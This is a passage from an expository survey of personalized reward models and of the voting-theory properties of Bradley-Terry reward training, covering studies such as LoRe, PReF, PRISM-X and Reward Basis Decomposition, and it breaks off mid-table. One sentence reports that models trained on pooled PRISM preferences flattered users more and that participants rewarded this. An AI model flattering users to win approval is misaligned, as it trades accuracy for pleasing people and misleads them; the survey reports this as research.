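Estimating one person's weights takes more data than most people provide. Each short-story reader made 60 choices, which were too few to determine five weights. A typical chatbot user compares far fewer responses and never scores them on separate criteria. Several research groups have therefore built reward models that learn a set of criteria from everyone's comparisons and estimate only the weights for each person.

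### Shared criteria and personal weights

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, proposed a model of this kind. The reward of response y to prompt x for user u is

rᵤ(x,y) = e(x,y)ᵀVwᵤ

The term e(x,y) is an *embedding*, the list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model uses to represent the prompt and response. V is a table with 4,096 rows and K columns, where K is small (between 2 and 50 in LoRe). Multiplying the embedding by one column of V gives the response's score on one learned criterion, so e(x,y)ᵀV is a list of K criterion scores. The superscript ᵀ means that the embedding is written as a row. The last term, wᵤ, holds user u's K weights, and multiplying the criterion scores by it gives their weighted sum.

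V is the same for everyone, so a response gets the same criterion scores for every user. Users can differ only in their weights, as the accuracy-minded and clarity-minded evaluators do.

Training uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of user u's choice is 1 / (1 + e^−(ΔᵀVwᵤ)), where Δ is the embedding of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The training algorithm adjusts V and all the users' weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It receives the comparisons and a label for who made each one, but no list of criteria. LoRe also requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1.

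When a new user arrives, V stays fixed and only their K weights need fitting. Suppose K is 2 and w is the new user's weight on the first criterion. In one pair, the user chooses a response that leads by 3 points on the first criterion and trails by 4 on the second. In another pair, they reject a response that leads by 1 and trails by 3. If the user applied their weights without error, the first choice would show that w is above 0.57 and the second that it is below 0.75. The Bradley-Terry model allows for error, so the fit looks for the w that maximizes the probability of both choices:

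1 / (1 + e^−(7w − 4)) × 1 / (1 + e^−(3 − 4w))

The maximum is at about 0.72, and more comparisons would make this estimate more precise. With V fixed, finding the weights is logistic regression, which is much easier than finding V and the weights together.

### What the first studies reported

Two other groups proposed the same architecture at about the same time. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, called their version PReF. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, called theirs a reward-feature model. Both allow negative weights, so one user can reward a quality that another penalizes. LoRe needs two columns pointing in opposite directions to represent the same disagreement.

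| Method | Evaluators | Comparisons used per person | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 1,286 people in the PRISM dataset | about 4 | predicted 71.0% of choices | 62.5% for one model trained on everyone |
| LoRe | 40 people comparing summaries of Reddit posts | 50 or 100 | predicted 65.6% of choices | 60.0% for one model trained on everyone |
| PReF | 28 volunteers | 15 | volunteers preferred its answers 67% of the time | GPT-4o's ordinary answers |
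| Reward-feature model | 500 simulated users | 10 | predicted about 70% of choices | chance level for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro |

PReF also chooses which comparisons to show a new user. It picks the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict from the user's answers so far. With 15 comparisons chosen this way, it did as well as with more than 40 random ones.

The PReF result comes from real people, but it does not isolate the effect of personal weights. The volunteers compared answers tailored to them with GPT-4o's ordinary answers, and some of the changes might have pleased almost anyone. Showing each volunteer an answer tailored to someone else would have been a better control. With only 28 volunteers, the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 57% to 77%.

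Barreto and colleagues built their simulated users from 13 measurable features, such as a response's length and the number of adverbs in it. Each user either liked or disliked each feature. When they used existing reward models as stand-ins for users, their method matched or beat an ordinary reward model in most cases. For that test they kept only the examples on which at least three stand-ins disagreed with the majority, so ordinary data would leave less room for improvement.

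They also tried refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to each simulated user. This gave no improvement, apparently because the model had learned its features without information about who made each choice. The shared criteria have to come from data that records how people differ.

A theoretical result in the same paper concerns how many people to ask. With m raters who each make n comparisons, the gap between a model's error in training and its error on the whole population is at most roughly proportional to

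√((A/n + B) / m)

where A is how much the error varies from one comparison to another for the same person, and B is how much the average error varies between people. More comparisons per person reduce only the A term. If the total number of comparisons is fixed, the bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a newly drawn rater. But estimating a particular person's weights still takes several comparisons from that person.

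### Smaller gains in later tests

PRISM, the largest dataset in the table, records how 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses in their own conversations. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) reran LoRe on PRISM in *One Adapts to Any* and found no advantage.

| Share of PRISM choices predicted | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everyone | 62.5% | 64.4% |
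| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.0% |

Most of the other personalized methods that Cai and colleagues tested did no better than the single model. Their own method learns a starting point that needs only one small adjustment to work well for most people, rather than fitting each person's weights from scratch. It correctly predicted 64.9% of choices with the embeddings that most of the other methods used, and 65.3% with those of a newer reward model. On the Reddit summaries, where each person had supplied more comparisons, LoRe beat the single model by half a percentage point.

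*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similarly modest gain on Reddit summaries. Its method gives each person a small set of adjustments to the reward model's internal parameters, so it can capture more than differences in how people weight the criteria. It correctly predicted 74.65% of choices, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method.

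A programming error probably explains at least part of LoRe's original advantage. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that the code released with LoRe stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list. The rejected responses therefore reached the model with extra brackets and quotation marks, which allowed it to identify the chosen response by punctuation. LoRe predicted about 98% of held-out choices with the error and about 59% without it, no better than the existing reward model that supplied the embeddings.

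LoRe's developers told Eldagla and colleagues that the error had affected their published results. The published PRISM figure was 71.0%, well below 98%, so it is unclear how much of it the error accounts for.

### Splitting the weights into a common and a personal part

Eldagla and colleagues wanted to measure how much the personal weights contribute. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, writes each user's weights as

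wᵤ = w̄ + δᵤ

where w̄ is the same for everyone and δᵤ is user u's deviation from it. The method fits V, w̄ and all the deviations together, with separate penalties that keep the common and personal parts from growing too large. Setting every δᵤ to zero then turns the result into a single reward model for the whole population. If the personal parts capture real differences, removing them should make the predictions worse.

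The researchers tested this on PRISM and on 200 people from Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons by about 15,000 people in five countries. The 200 had judged English responses and made a median of 225 comparisons each. On Community Alignment, removing the personal parts barely changed the share of held-out choices predicted correctly, raising it by 0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. On PRISM, a user's own fitted weights predicted their choices no better than another user's did.

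The common part was useful. On Community Alignment, the full model predicted about 67% of held-out choices, compared with 64% for the existing reward model and 61% for the corrected LoRe. LoRe fitted 99.5% of its training comparisons, so it had largely memorized them.

The researchers also fitted the model without 60 of the users, then learned personal weights for these users from a few of their comparisons.

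| Comparisons from each new user | Common weights only | With personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Personal weights never helped, and with five or ten comparisons they seem to have fitted noise.

A method that cannot detect personal differences would produce the same result, so the researchers also created 60 artificial users with known preferences. These users judged the same responses, and on 37% of the distinct pairs at least two of them made opposite choices. A user's own fitted weights predicted that user's held-out choices 40 percentage points more accurately than another user's weights did. In both real datasets, the difference was about zero.

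In another check, they used PRISM's embeddings but gave half the users an artificial preference and the other half its opposite. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with only 15 comparisons per user. The method can therefore find strong personal differences in a dataset with as little data per person as PRISM.

### Why personal differences could still exist

Eldagla and colleagues note that real differences between people's preferences could be weaker than the planted ones or take another form, and that all their results rely on embeddings from one reward model. They therefore do not conclude that people have the same preferences. Even among the artificial users, the method matched only about half to their own preferences.

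Differences in weights may also change too few verdicts for this test to detect. When accuracy and clarity correlate at 0.8, the accuracy-minded and clarity-minded evaluators disagree on only 6% of pairs. A compromise set of weights would contradict each of them on about 3%, so separate weights could improve predictions by at most about 3 percentage points, even if both evaluators were perfectly consistent. Those 3% are also the closest calls, where real people choose least consistently. The artificial users disagreed much more, because some liked what others disliked.

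The embeddings might also lack the relevant information. They came from a reward model trained without distinguishing between people, and Barreto and colleagues found that such a model's features were a poor basis for personal weights. Planting a preference directly in the embeddings doesn't test for this problem, because it guarantees that the information is there.

PRISM also has little data per person. The median user had only 15 held-out comparisons, so if a model is right 63% of the time, its measured accuracy for a single user would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The average over 1,029 users is far more precise, but it reveals little about any one person. PRISM's participants also wrote their own prompts, so they rarely judged the same responses. If one person seems to value brevity more than another, they may simply have asked questions that suit short answers.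 Shenfeld and colleagues needed several people's judgments of the same pair, so they had language models simulate different users and added those judgments to PRISM. Data size is less of a problem for Community Alignment, where personal weights did not help even for people with at least 250 comparisons.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a small benefit when people judged models trained on their own preferences. They invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years and had each talk to four models without knowing which was which. One model had learned from everyone's PRISM ratings together. Another had also learned a short code for each person, which was a weighted mix of shared components. The third was an ordinary model, and the fourth received a description of the person in its instructions.

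| Model | Chosen as best first response | Rating compared with the ordinary model, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone, with a personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

About three quarters of the improvement in ratings came from training on everyone's preferences. The personal code added only 1.5 points, though the gain was statistically significant. Changes in participants' preferences probably don't explain the small benefit, since 92% agreed that what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave still reflected their views.

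Kirk and colleagues also tested an assumption behind many studies of personal weights, that AI models can stand in for people. They gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and conversations and asked it to rank the four models as that person would. It picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. Success with simulated users is therefore weak evidence that a method captures real people's weights.

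### Learned criteria need not match named ones

Even when personal weights improve predictions, it can be hard to tell which criteria they apply to. Training selects whatever columns of V help predict choices, and nothing makes each column correspond to a single criterion, such as accuracy or clarity. A column might mix accuracy with length and politeness.

The columns are not even uniquely determined. Suppose a model has learned accuracy and clarity as its two criteria. Replace them with the sum of the two scores and the difference between them, accuracy minus clarity. The weights of 0.7 and 0.3 then become 0.5 and 0.2, because

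0.5 × (accuracy + clarity) + 0.2 × (accuracy − clarity) = 0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × clarity

In the same way, 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.5 and −0.1. Every total stays the same, so we can't tell from any set of comparisons which description is right. Both evaluators value both criteria to different degrees in the original description, whereas in the new one they give the sum equal weight and have opposite preferences about the difference.

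In general, for any matrix R that has an inverse,

(VR)(R⁻¹wᵤ) = Vwᵤ

so V can be replaced by VR if each user's weights change to R⁻¹wᵤ. The penalties in Reward Basis Decomposition do not prevent this, because they depend only on the products Vw̄ and Vδᵤ. These products are meaningful, but individual columns and weights are not. The method can show that two users have different overall rewards, but not that they put different weights on the third criterion.

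LoRe requires weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, which reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it. Suppose one criterion is 80% accuracy and 20% clarity, and another is 30% accuracy and 70% clarity. Weighting these mixtures 0.8 and 0.2 gives the accuracy-minded evaluator's totals, and weighting them 0.2 and 0.8 gives the clarity-minded evaluator's.

Researchers can try to name the criteria after learning them. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 look at the responses that scored highest and lowest on each learned dimension and suggest a label. Some of the labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", resembled the traits they had given their simulated users. With real users, researchers have no list of assigned traits to check the labels against.

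Eldagla and colleagues compared their common reward with 11 named concepts. For each concept, a language model wrote pairs of responses that differed in that respect, and they took the average difference between the pairs' embeddings as the concept's direction. The common reward was significantly but weakly related to seven concepts. The directions depended on which language model wrote the examples. On a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), two models' directions for the same concept had an average similarity of 0.67, but for repetition the similarity was −0.25.

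Starting from a fixed list of criteria avoids the naming problem, because the developer can say what each weight refers to. For example, *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) describes a method that infers weights on 29 rewards chosen in advance. Each of two simulated users preferred a model trained with their own inferred weights to one trained with equal weights or with the other user's weights. However, a fixed list misses anything a user cares about that is not on it.

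In either approach, fitted weights can also reflect disagreements about scores, not just differences in priorities. For example, a specialist may find technical language clear while a beginner finds it confusing, so they would give the same text different clarity scores. A model that uses the same scores for every evaluator can only represent this as a difference in weights, perhaps on a criterion related to jargon.

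### One person's answer and everyone's decision

For answers that only one person reads, the weights don't need names as long as they predict what that person prefers. Barreto and colleagues describe a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. Giving everyone the more popular answer leaves 49% dissatisfied. Choosing between the answers at random, in proportion to their popularity, leaves everyone dissatisfied about half the time. A system that can predict each user's preference can give everyone the answer they want. Existing methods can do this without a separate language model for each person, by steering one model or combining a few, using weights supplied when the user asks a question.

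However, people in a short test may not choose what serves them best. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, both models trained on PRISM preferences flattered users more and acted more like a friend than the models without that training, and participants rewarded these traits.

Separate weights cannot settle a decision that applies to everyone. Suppose a hospital must print either response A or response B as a leaflet for all its patients. The accuracy-minded evaluator's weights put A ahead by 0.9, and the clarity-minded evaluator's put B ahead by 1.2. The two sets of weights do not determine which evaluator the hospital should follow.

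Adding up the leads would favour B, but the total is meaningful only if a point of reward means the same for both people. In a Bradley-Terry model without LoRe's restriction on the weights, the size of a lead also reflects how consistently someone chooses. An evaluator who made the same choices more consistently would get larger leads and more influence on the total, even if the decision mattered no more to them.

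## What happens when one reward model is trained on everyone's choices?

Developers usually pool all the evaluators' comparisons and train a single reward model on them. Training then works like an election, because it turns conflicting choices into one ranking, even if nobody chose a voting rule. Ge and colleagues analyse this process in a framework they call *linear social choice*.

In this model, every item has a list of numerical features, which play the role of criterion scores. Each evaluator ranks the items by a weighted sum of the same features. The aggregate must also be a weighted sum, so the reward of an item is

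r = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

where x₁ is the item's first feature and θ₁ is the aggregate's weight on it. Weights can be negative. The aggregation rule sees the features and everyone's rankings, but not anyone's weights. This corresponds to a reward model whose developers keep a language model's embedding fixed and train only the final layer. Real evaluators compare a few pairs instead of ranking everything, so any failure in this model occurs despite unusually complete data.

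If the aggregate must be a weighted sum, many rankings are impossible. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three items whose only feature has values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them 2, 1, 0 and a negative weight ranks them 0, 1, 2. No weight produces any of the other four rankings, so the middle item can never come first.

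### Two requirements

*Pareto optimality* requires that if every evaluator prefers one item to another, the aggregate ranks it higher too. For example, response A dominates response C, so everyone with positive weights prefers A, and the reward model must give A the higher reward. The same applies when there is a trade-off between two items but evaluators still agree. If every evaluator puts a weight of at least 0.6 on accuracy, they all prefer A to B, so the reward model must give A a higher reward than B.

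*Pairwise majority consistency* requires the aggregate to return the ranking formed by the majority's choices over all pairs, if those choices form a ranking that some weights can produce. Suppose three evaluators have accuracy weights of 0.58, 0.58 and 0.10. The first two rank the responses A, B, C and the third ranks them B, A, C. Majorities prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, so the aggregate must rank them A, B, C.

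Sometimes the majority's choices do not form a ranking. If three evaluators rank three items XYZ, YZX and ZXY, two prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No reward model can agree with all three majorities, however good its features are. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) therefore separates a reward model's error into a part caused by poor features and a part caused by preferences that no single score can express. Pairwise majority consistency imposes no requirement on a cycle like this.

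### How training can reverse a unanimous preference

Bradley-Terry training chooses the weights that minimize a total loss. Each time an evaluator prefers one item to another, the total grows by ℓ(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), where x is the reward of the rejected item minus that of the preferred one. Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that minimizes such a total fails both requirements if ℓ can fall below its value at 0 and is either strictly convex or both convex and never decreasing. The Bradley-Terry loss meets these conditions, as do two other common choices, exponential loss and hinge loss. A rule fails a requirement if it violates that requirement for at least one set of items and rankings, so violations need not be frequent.

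The proof starts with three items whose features are a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Suppose two thirds of the evaluators rank them a, b, c and the rest rank them c, b, a. If training could fit each pair separately, it would give the majority's choice a lead of 0.69, the lead at which the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that two thirds of evaluators will choose it. But a's lead over c is the sum of a's lead over b and b's lead over c, so the three leads cannot all be 0.69. In the best overall fit, a leads b by 0.47 and b leads c by 0.47, so a leads c by 0.94.

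Only the first feature differs between a and b, so a's lead over b is θ₁. Both features differ between b and c, so b's lead over c is θ₁ + θ₂. These leads are equal only if θ₂ is 0, which means the reward model gives the second feature no weight.

The proof then adds a slightly altered copy of each item. For one size of alteration, the table shows the rewards that minimize the Bradley-Terry loss over all 15 pairs.

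| Item | Features | Majority's score, weights (1, 3) | Minority's score, weights (−1, 0) | Trained reward, weights (0.42, 0.09) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.93 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.51 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every evaluator prefers c′ to c, but the trained reward model ranks c above c′. The model also violates pairwise majority consistency, because two thirds of the evaluators share a ranking that a weighted sum can produce, and the model produces a different one. In the published proof, the majority has weights of 1 and 1, which would rank c′ below c. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the proof contains an incorrect value and that correcting it is enough to establish the theorem.

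The reversal happens because the comparisons do not record how strongly anyone prefers an item. The majority cares three times as much about the second feature as about the first, and scores b 4 points above c but only 1 point below a. But both comparisons split the evaluators two to one, so training treats the gaps as about equal and gives the second feature hardly any weight. c′ beats c only if the second feature has more than twice the weight of the first.

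The unanimous comparison pulls the weights in that direction only weakly, because c and c′ are so similar. The loss for this pair is 0.71 per evaluator, and a tie would lower it only to 0.69. Any weights that put c′ ahead would increase the loss on the other 14 pairs by more than they would reduce it on this one.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, describe the limit on the size of the weights as a budget. When evaluators disagree, giving one item a large lead over another increases the loss, so training keeps the weights small and prioritizes the comparisons that reduce the loss most. These are between very different items or in directions that occur often in the data.

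They show that a budget can cause a reversal even with one evaluator. Suppose the evaluator's weights are 0.5 and 1, and the items are (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). The evaluator scores them 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the third item ranks above the second. If training must keep the sum of the squared weights at 1, it produces weights of about 1 and 0.05. The third item's reward is then −0.09, which puts it below the second. Nearly all of the budget goes to the first feature, which separates the first item from the other two.

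Hollender and Kraiczy also apply the theorem to written principles, treating each one as a voter. AI developers sometimes have a model judge which response is more helpful or less toxic, and train on the results. If the resulting reward model violates Pareto optimality, it can give a higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another.

### More flexible reward models

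If training can give each response any reward, with no restriction to weighted sums, Bradley-Terry training respects unanimity. It then ranks the responses in the same order as the *Borda count*, a voting rule from the 18th century. A response's Borda score is the share of votes it wins, averaged over comparisons with randomly drawn responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the loss is as low as possible, changing the reward of any one response cannot lower it further. This is true only if the response's average predicted chance of winning equals its actual share of wins:

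Borda score of y = average over z of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

The right-hand side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who worked on it before Bradley and Terry.

If everyone prefers one response to another, the Borda count ranks the preferred one at least as high against any third response in votes won, and so higher overall. But its top response can differ from the one most evaluators rank first. Suppose two evaluators rank four responses W, X, Y, Z and a third ranks them X, Y, Z, W. W wins two thirds of the votes in each of its comparisons, so its score is 0.67. X wins one third of the votes against W and all of them against Y and Z, so its score is 0.78. The reward model puts X first, although two of the three evaluators prefer W to every other response.

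With only W and X in the data, W would have come first. If Y and Z are slightly worse paraphrases of X, X wins because the data include three versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk for language models, which often generate many versions of one answer. They describe a correction that gives a response less weight when the data include many similar ones, but somebody has to decide how to measure similarity.

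Real reward models are more flexible than a weighted sum of fixed features, but they still cannot assign every response's reward independently. To test whether some extra flexibility is enough to prevent violations, Hollender and Kraiczy let the reward be a polynomial in the features, which can include squares, products and higher powers. For every maximum degree, they found a set of items on which Bradley-Terry training still breaks both requirements. The sets grow with the degree, from four items for a linear model to eight for a quadratic model and 112 for a model of degree 10. They also proved that Pareto optimality can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and a limit on the size of the parameters. All these examples use two features and three evaluators. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that deeper networks and transformers of a fixed size can fail in the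 same way.

### Counting only majorities

In the linear model, the common practice of training only on the majority's choice for each pair guarantees pairwise majority consistency for any loss that never decreases and can fall below its value at 0. If some weights agree with every majority, scaling them up brings the loss as close as possible to its minimum, and weights that produce any other ranking cannot do that.

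Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only majority preferences fails Pareto optimality. In their example, eight items each have 1 or −1 on one of four features and 0 on the others, and a ninth, compromise item has 0.2 on every feature. If the weights are scaled so that the largest in absolute value is 1 or −1, the compromise item has a reward of at most 0.8 and one of the other items has a reward of 1, so no weights can put the compromise item first.

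Suppose five evaluators rank these items and a majority prefers the compromise item to each of the others. Any weighted sum still ranks some other item above it. For each item that could be ranked above it, Ge and colleagues construct a set of five rankings with the same majority preferences, in which every evaluator prefers the compromise item to that one. A rule that uses only the majority preferences returns the same ranking for all of these sets, so it violates a unanimous preference in at least one.

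Ge and colleagues designed a rule called *Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality* that meets both requirements. An item's Copeland score is the number of other items it beats by majority. The rule fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the remaining items that some set of weights could place there without changing the positions already filled or violating a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score.

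The rule satisfies Pareto optimality because it excludes every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. At least one ranking always remains, because each evaluator's own ranking respects every unanimous preference and comes from a weighted sum. The rule also satisfies pairwise majority consistency. When the majority's choices form a ranking, the Copeland scores put the items in that order, and the rule returns that ranking if some weights can produce it.

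In the six-item example, Leximax Copeland returns the majority's ranking and puts c′ above c. It would return the same ranking if the minority had 49% of the votes instead of a third. Another, less obvious weakness is that the rule can return the same ranking for two groups of evaluators separately but a different one when the groups are combined.

The rule needs only the unanimous preferences and the majority's choice on each pair, which developers could estimate from a sample. But the number of checks can grow with the square of the number of items. The guarantee also assumes that every evaluator ranks by a weighted sum of the available features. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the rule returns nothing if no set of weights is consistent with every unanimous preference.

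### Averaging the evaluators' weights

If developers know each evaluator's weights, they can average them. An item's lead under the average weights is the average of its leads under the individual weights. If every evaluator has a positive w·d, the average is positive too, so an item that every evaluator prefers to another always scores higher under the average weights. In the six-item example, the average weights are 0.33 and 2. They give c′ a reward of 0.07, so it beats c.

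But averaging can overrule a majority. The accuracy weights of 0.58, 0.58 and 0.10 average 0.42. A's lead over B is then 3 × 0.42 − 4 × 0.58 = −1.06, so B wins although two of the three evaluators prefer A. The two who prefer A favour it by only 0.06 points each, while the third favours B by 3.3. Whether this is a fault depends on whether strong preferences should count for more than weak ones.

Averaging can also give a minority less influence than its size would suggest. Feffer and colleagues studied a population of two groups, where the members of each group share the same weights. They found that when the groups disagree, the minority wins a smaller share of cases than its share of the population, and that the gap grows as the groups' disagreement increases. Suppose the minority is 30% of the population, the two groups' weight vectors have the same length, and score differences are equally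 likely to point in any direction. The minority then wins 26% of the disputed cases if the vectors are 90° apart, and 13% if they are 150° apart.

Evaluators also have a reason to exaggerate their weights, because doing so moves the average further. Feffer and colleagues found that when each group reports whatever suits it best, there may be no stable outcome. In any stable outcome where neither group randomizes its report, the majority wins every dispute.

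*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used data from the Moral Machine, a website where people decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The researchers estimated weights for each of 1.3 million people from 18 million comparisons, about 14 per person, and averaged them into one model.

### Finding a common scale

The average is meaningful only if everyone's weights are on a common scale, and comparisons alone do not establish one. The third evaluator's weights of 0.10 and 0.90 rank every pair of responses the same way as weights of 0.003 and 0.027. With the smaller weights, B's lead for that evaluator shrinks from 3.3 to 0.1, and A comes out ahead on average.

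Making everyone's weights add up to 1 does not fully solve this problem, because the result still depends on the scale used to score each criterion. Averaging the accuracy-minded and clarity-minded evaluators' weights gives 0.55 for accuracy and 0.45 for clarity, which puts B ahead by 0.15. Now suppose both evaluators mark accuracy out of 100 and adjust their weights so that none of their verdicts change. When rescaled to add up to 1, the new weights for accuracy and clarity are 0.19 and 0.81 for the accuracy-minded evaluator and 0.06 and 0.94 for the clarity-minded one, and averaging them puts A ahead.

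Some such convention is still necessary, because without one, a single evaluator with a very strong preference could outweigh any number of others. In *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2025) make each evaluator's weights add up to 1, and do the same for each item's features. They regard this as giving everyone equal influence.

They also calculate how much a rule can lose by using rankings instead of weights. Their measure, *distortion*, is the highest total score any item gets from all evaluators, divided by the total for the item the rule picks. With d features, any rule that doesn't randomize has a worst-case distortion of at least the order of d². For rules that can randomize, the best achievable worst-case distortion is of the order of √d.

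Under the Bradley-Terry model, inconsistent choices give some information about how strongly evaluators prefer a response, but pooled choices are not enough to find its average lead. Suppose two thirds of evaluators favour a response by 1 point and one third oppose it by 3.23. The first group chooses it 73% of the time and the second 4%, so the overall rate is 50%. Evaluators who were all indifferent would produce the same pooled data, but the average lead would be 0 instead of −0.41.

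Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions and with unlimited data, two comparisons per person can be enough to work out how preferences vary across a population of evaluators who use weighted sums. This requires developers to record which comparisons came from the same person.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Averaging has a well-known justification in welfare economics. In 1955, John Harsanyi considered how to combine people's preferences over lotteries, such as a 50% chance of one outcome and a 50% chance of another. He assumed that each person ranks lotteries by their expected utility, and that the aggregate does too. He also assumed that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the aggregate. As *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) explains, the aggregate's utility must then be a weighted sum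 of the individual utilities, plus a constant:

U = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ + constant

α₁ is the weight on the first person, not on a criterion. If the aggregate must also rank one option strictly above another whenever everyone does, the α's can be chosen to be nonnegative. Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but other economists have since proved the result in several ways.

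In linear social choice, each evaluator's utility is a weighted sum of the features, so the theorem says that the aggregate's weights must be a sum of the evaluators' weights, each multiplied by an α that is not negative. Averaging is the special case where all the α's are equal. The trained weights in the six-item example do not have this form. The only way to write (0.42, 0.09) as a combination of the two groups' weights is

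(0.42, 0.09) = 0.03 × (1, 3) − 0.39 × (−1, 0)

The minority's weights have a negative multiplier, so the reward model partly does the opposite of what the minority wants.

The theorem requires the aggregate to respect unanimous preferences between lotteries over items, as well as Pareto optimality over a fixed list of items. Lotteries can mix items in different proportions, so the differences between them cover every direction that the features allow. Leximax Copeland guarantees that unanimous preferences are respected only among the items it ranks, so its weights can still contradict a unanimous preference about a new response.

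*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that the result is still close to a weighted sum when unanimity is violated slightly. But the theorem does not determine how much each person should count. According to *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024), the theorem could not guarantee equal α's unless the sizes of different people's utilities could be meaningfully compared. The paper suggests averaging people's choice probabilities instead, which requires no common scale. If the three evaluators apply their weights without error, this method would choose A over B two thirds of the time.

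Harsanyi's theorem also fails when people's preferences rest on their own subjective probabilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that AI researchers often cite the theorem to justify aggregating preferences, and criticizes that approach on practical, political and foundational grounds.

### Changing the comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy looked for a way to prevent violations by changing the data while keeping Bradley-Terry training. They proved that a linear reward model respects every unanimous preference, including those about new items, if the differences between compared items all have the same length and point in all directions equally often. The result also requires at least two evaluators to have weights that point in different directions.

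Under these conditions, rotating the reward model's weight vector towards an evaluator's always lowers that evaluator's share of the loss. If the reward model contradicts a preference that all evaluators share, some rotation brings its vector closer to every evaluator's at once. That rotation would lower the total loss, so the loss was not at its minimum.

For Bradley-Terry training, the result is in fact a form of averaging. If t is the chosen item's lead, the loss is

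ln(1 + e^−t) = ln(e^(t/2) + e^(−t/2)) − t/2

The first term is the same whichever item the evaluator chose, and over evenly spread comparisons its total depends only on the length of the reward model's weight arrow. The second term therefore determines the arrow's direction. Its total is lowest when the arrow points the same way as the average of the evaluators' arrows, with each scaled to the same length before averaging.

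Evenly spread data therefore guarantee that the reward model follows unanimous preferences, but not that it follows majority preferences. The evaluators with accuracy weights of 0.58, 0.58 and 0.10 would still get a reward model that prefers B. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that pairwise majority consistency can fail in this setting, but they question whether it is desirable. If 51% of evaluators have one set of weights and 49% have another, pairwise majority consistency requires the reward model to follow the 51% completely, and a small shift in opinion would make it follow the other group instead.

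Developers can easily rescale the differences to the same length. Covering all directions evenly is harder and may require new comparisons, since an embedding can have hundreds of dimensions. The guarantee also holds if the lengths vary, as long as they are bounded and vary in the same way for every direction and evaluator. If the differences are longer in some directions than in others, Bradley-Terry training can break a unanimous preference even when the directions are covered evenly. Hollender and Kraiczy do not calculate how many comparisons a finite dataset would need.

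### Violations in real data

Nasipuri and colleagues took the comparisons as given and changed the reward model. They add an adjustment to each item's reward:

r = θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ + ε

where ε can be different for every item. With three items at 0, 1 and 2, a weight of 1 and an adjustment of 1.001 for the middle item are enough to put it first. The method looks for the smallest total adjustment that satisfies every unanimous and majority preference. If the majorities form cycles, it drops some majority preferences to break them, but never a unanimous one. It always finds a solution, even when the evaluators do not rank by weighted sums.

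However, developers can't calculate ε for a response that was not in the data, so they can apply only the weights to new responses. Without the adjustments, the weights may still break the requirements. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore designed a second version that also penalizes the weights for each preference they fail to satisfy on their own. This reduces the violations but requires larger adjustments.

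They tested it on data from an experiment in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. The features came from a general-purpose text embedding with 768 numbers per statement, which they compressed in some tests. The table shows how many preferences the weights reversed without the adjustments.

| Features | Statements | Unanimous preferences reversed: Bradley-Terry | Unanimous preferences reversed: new method | Other majority preferences reversed: Bradley-Terry | Other majority preferences reversed: new method |
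|---|---|---|---|---|---|
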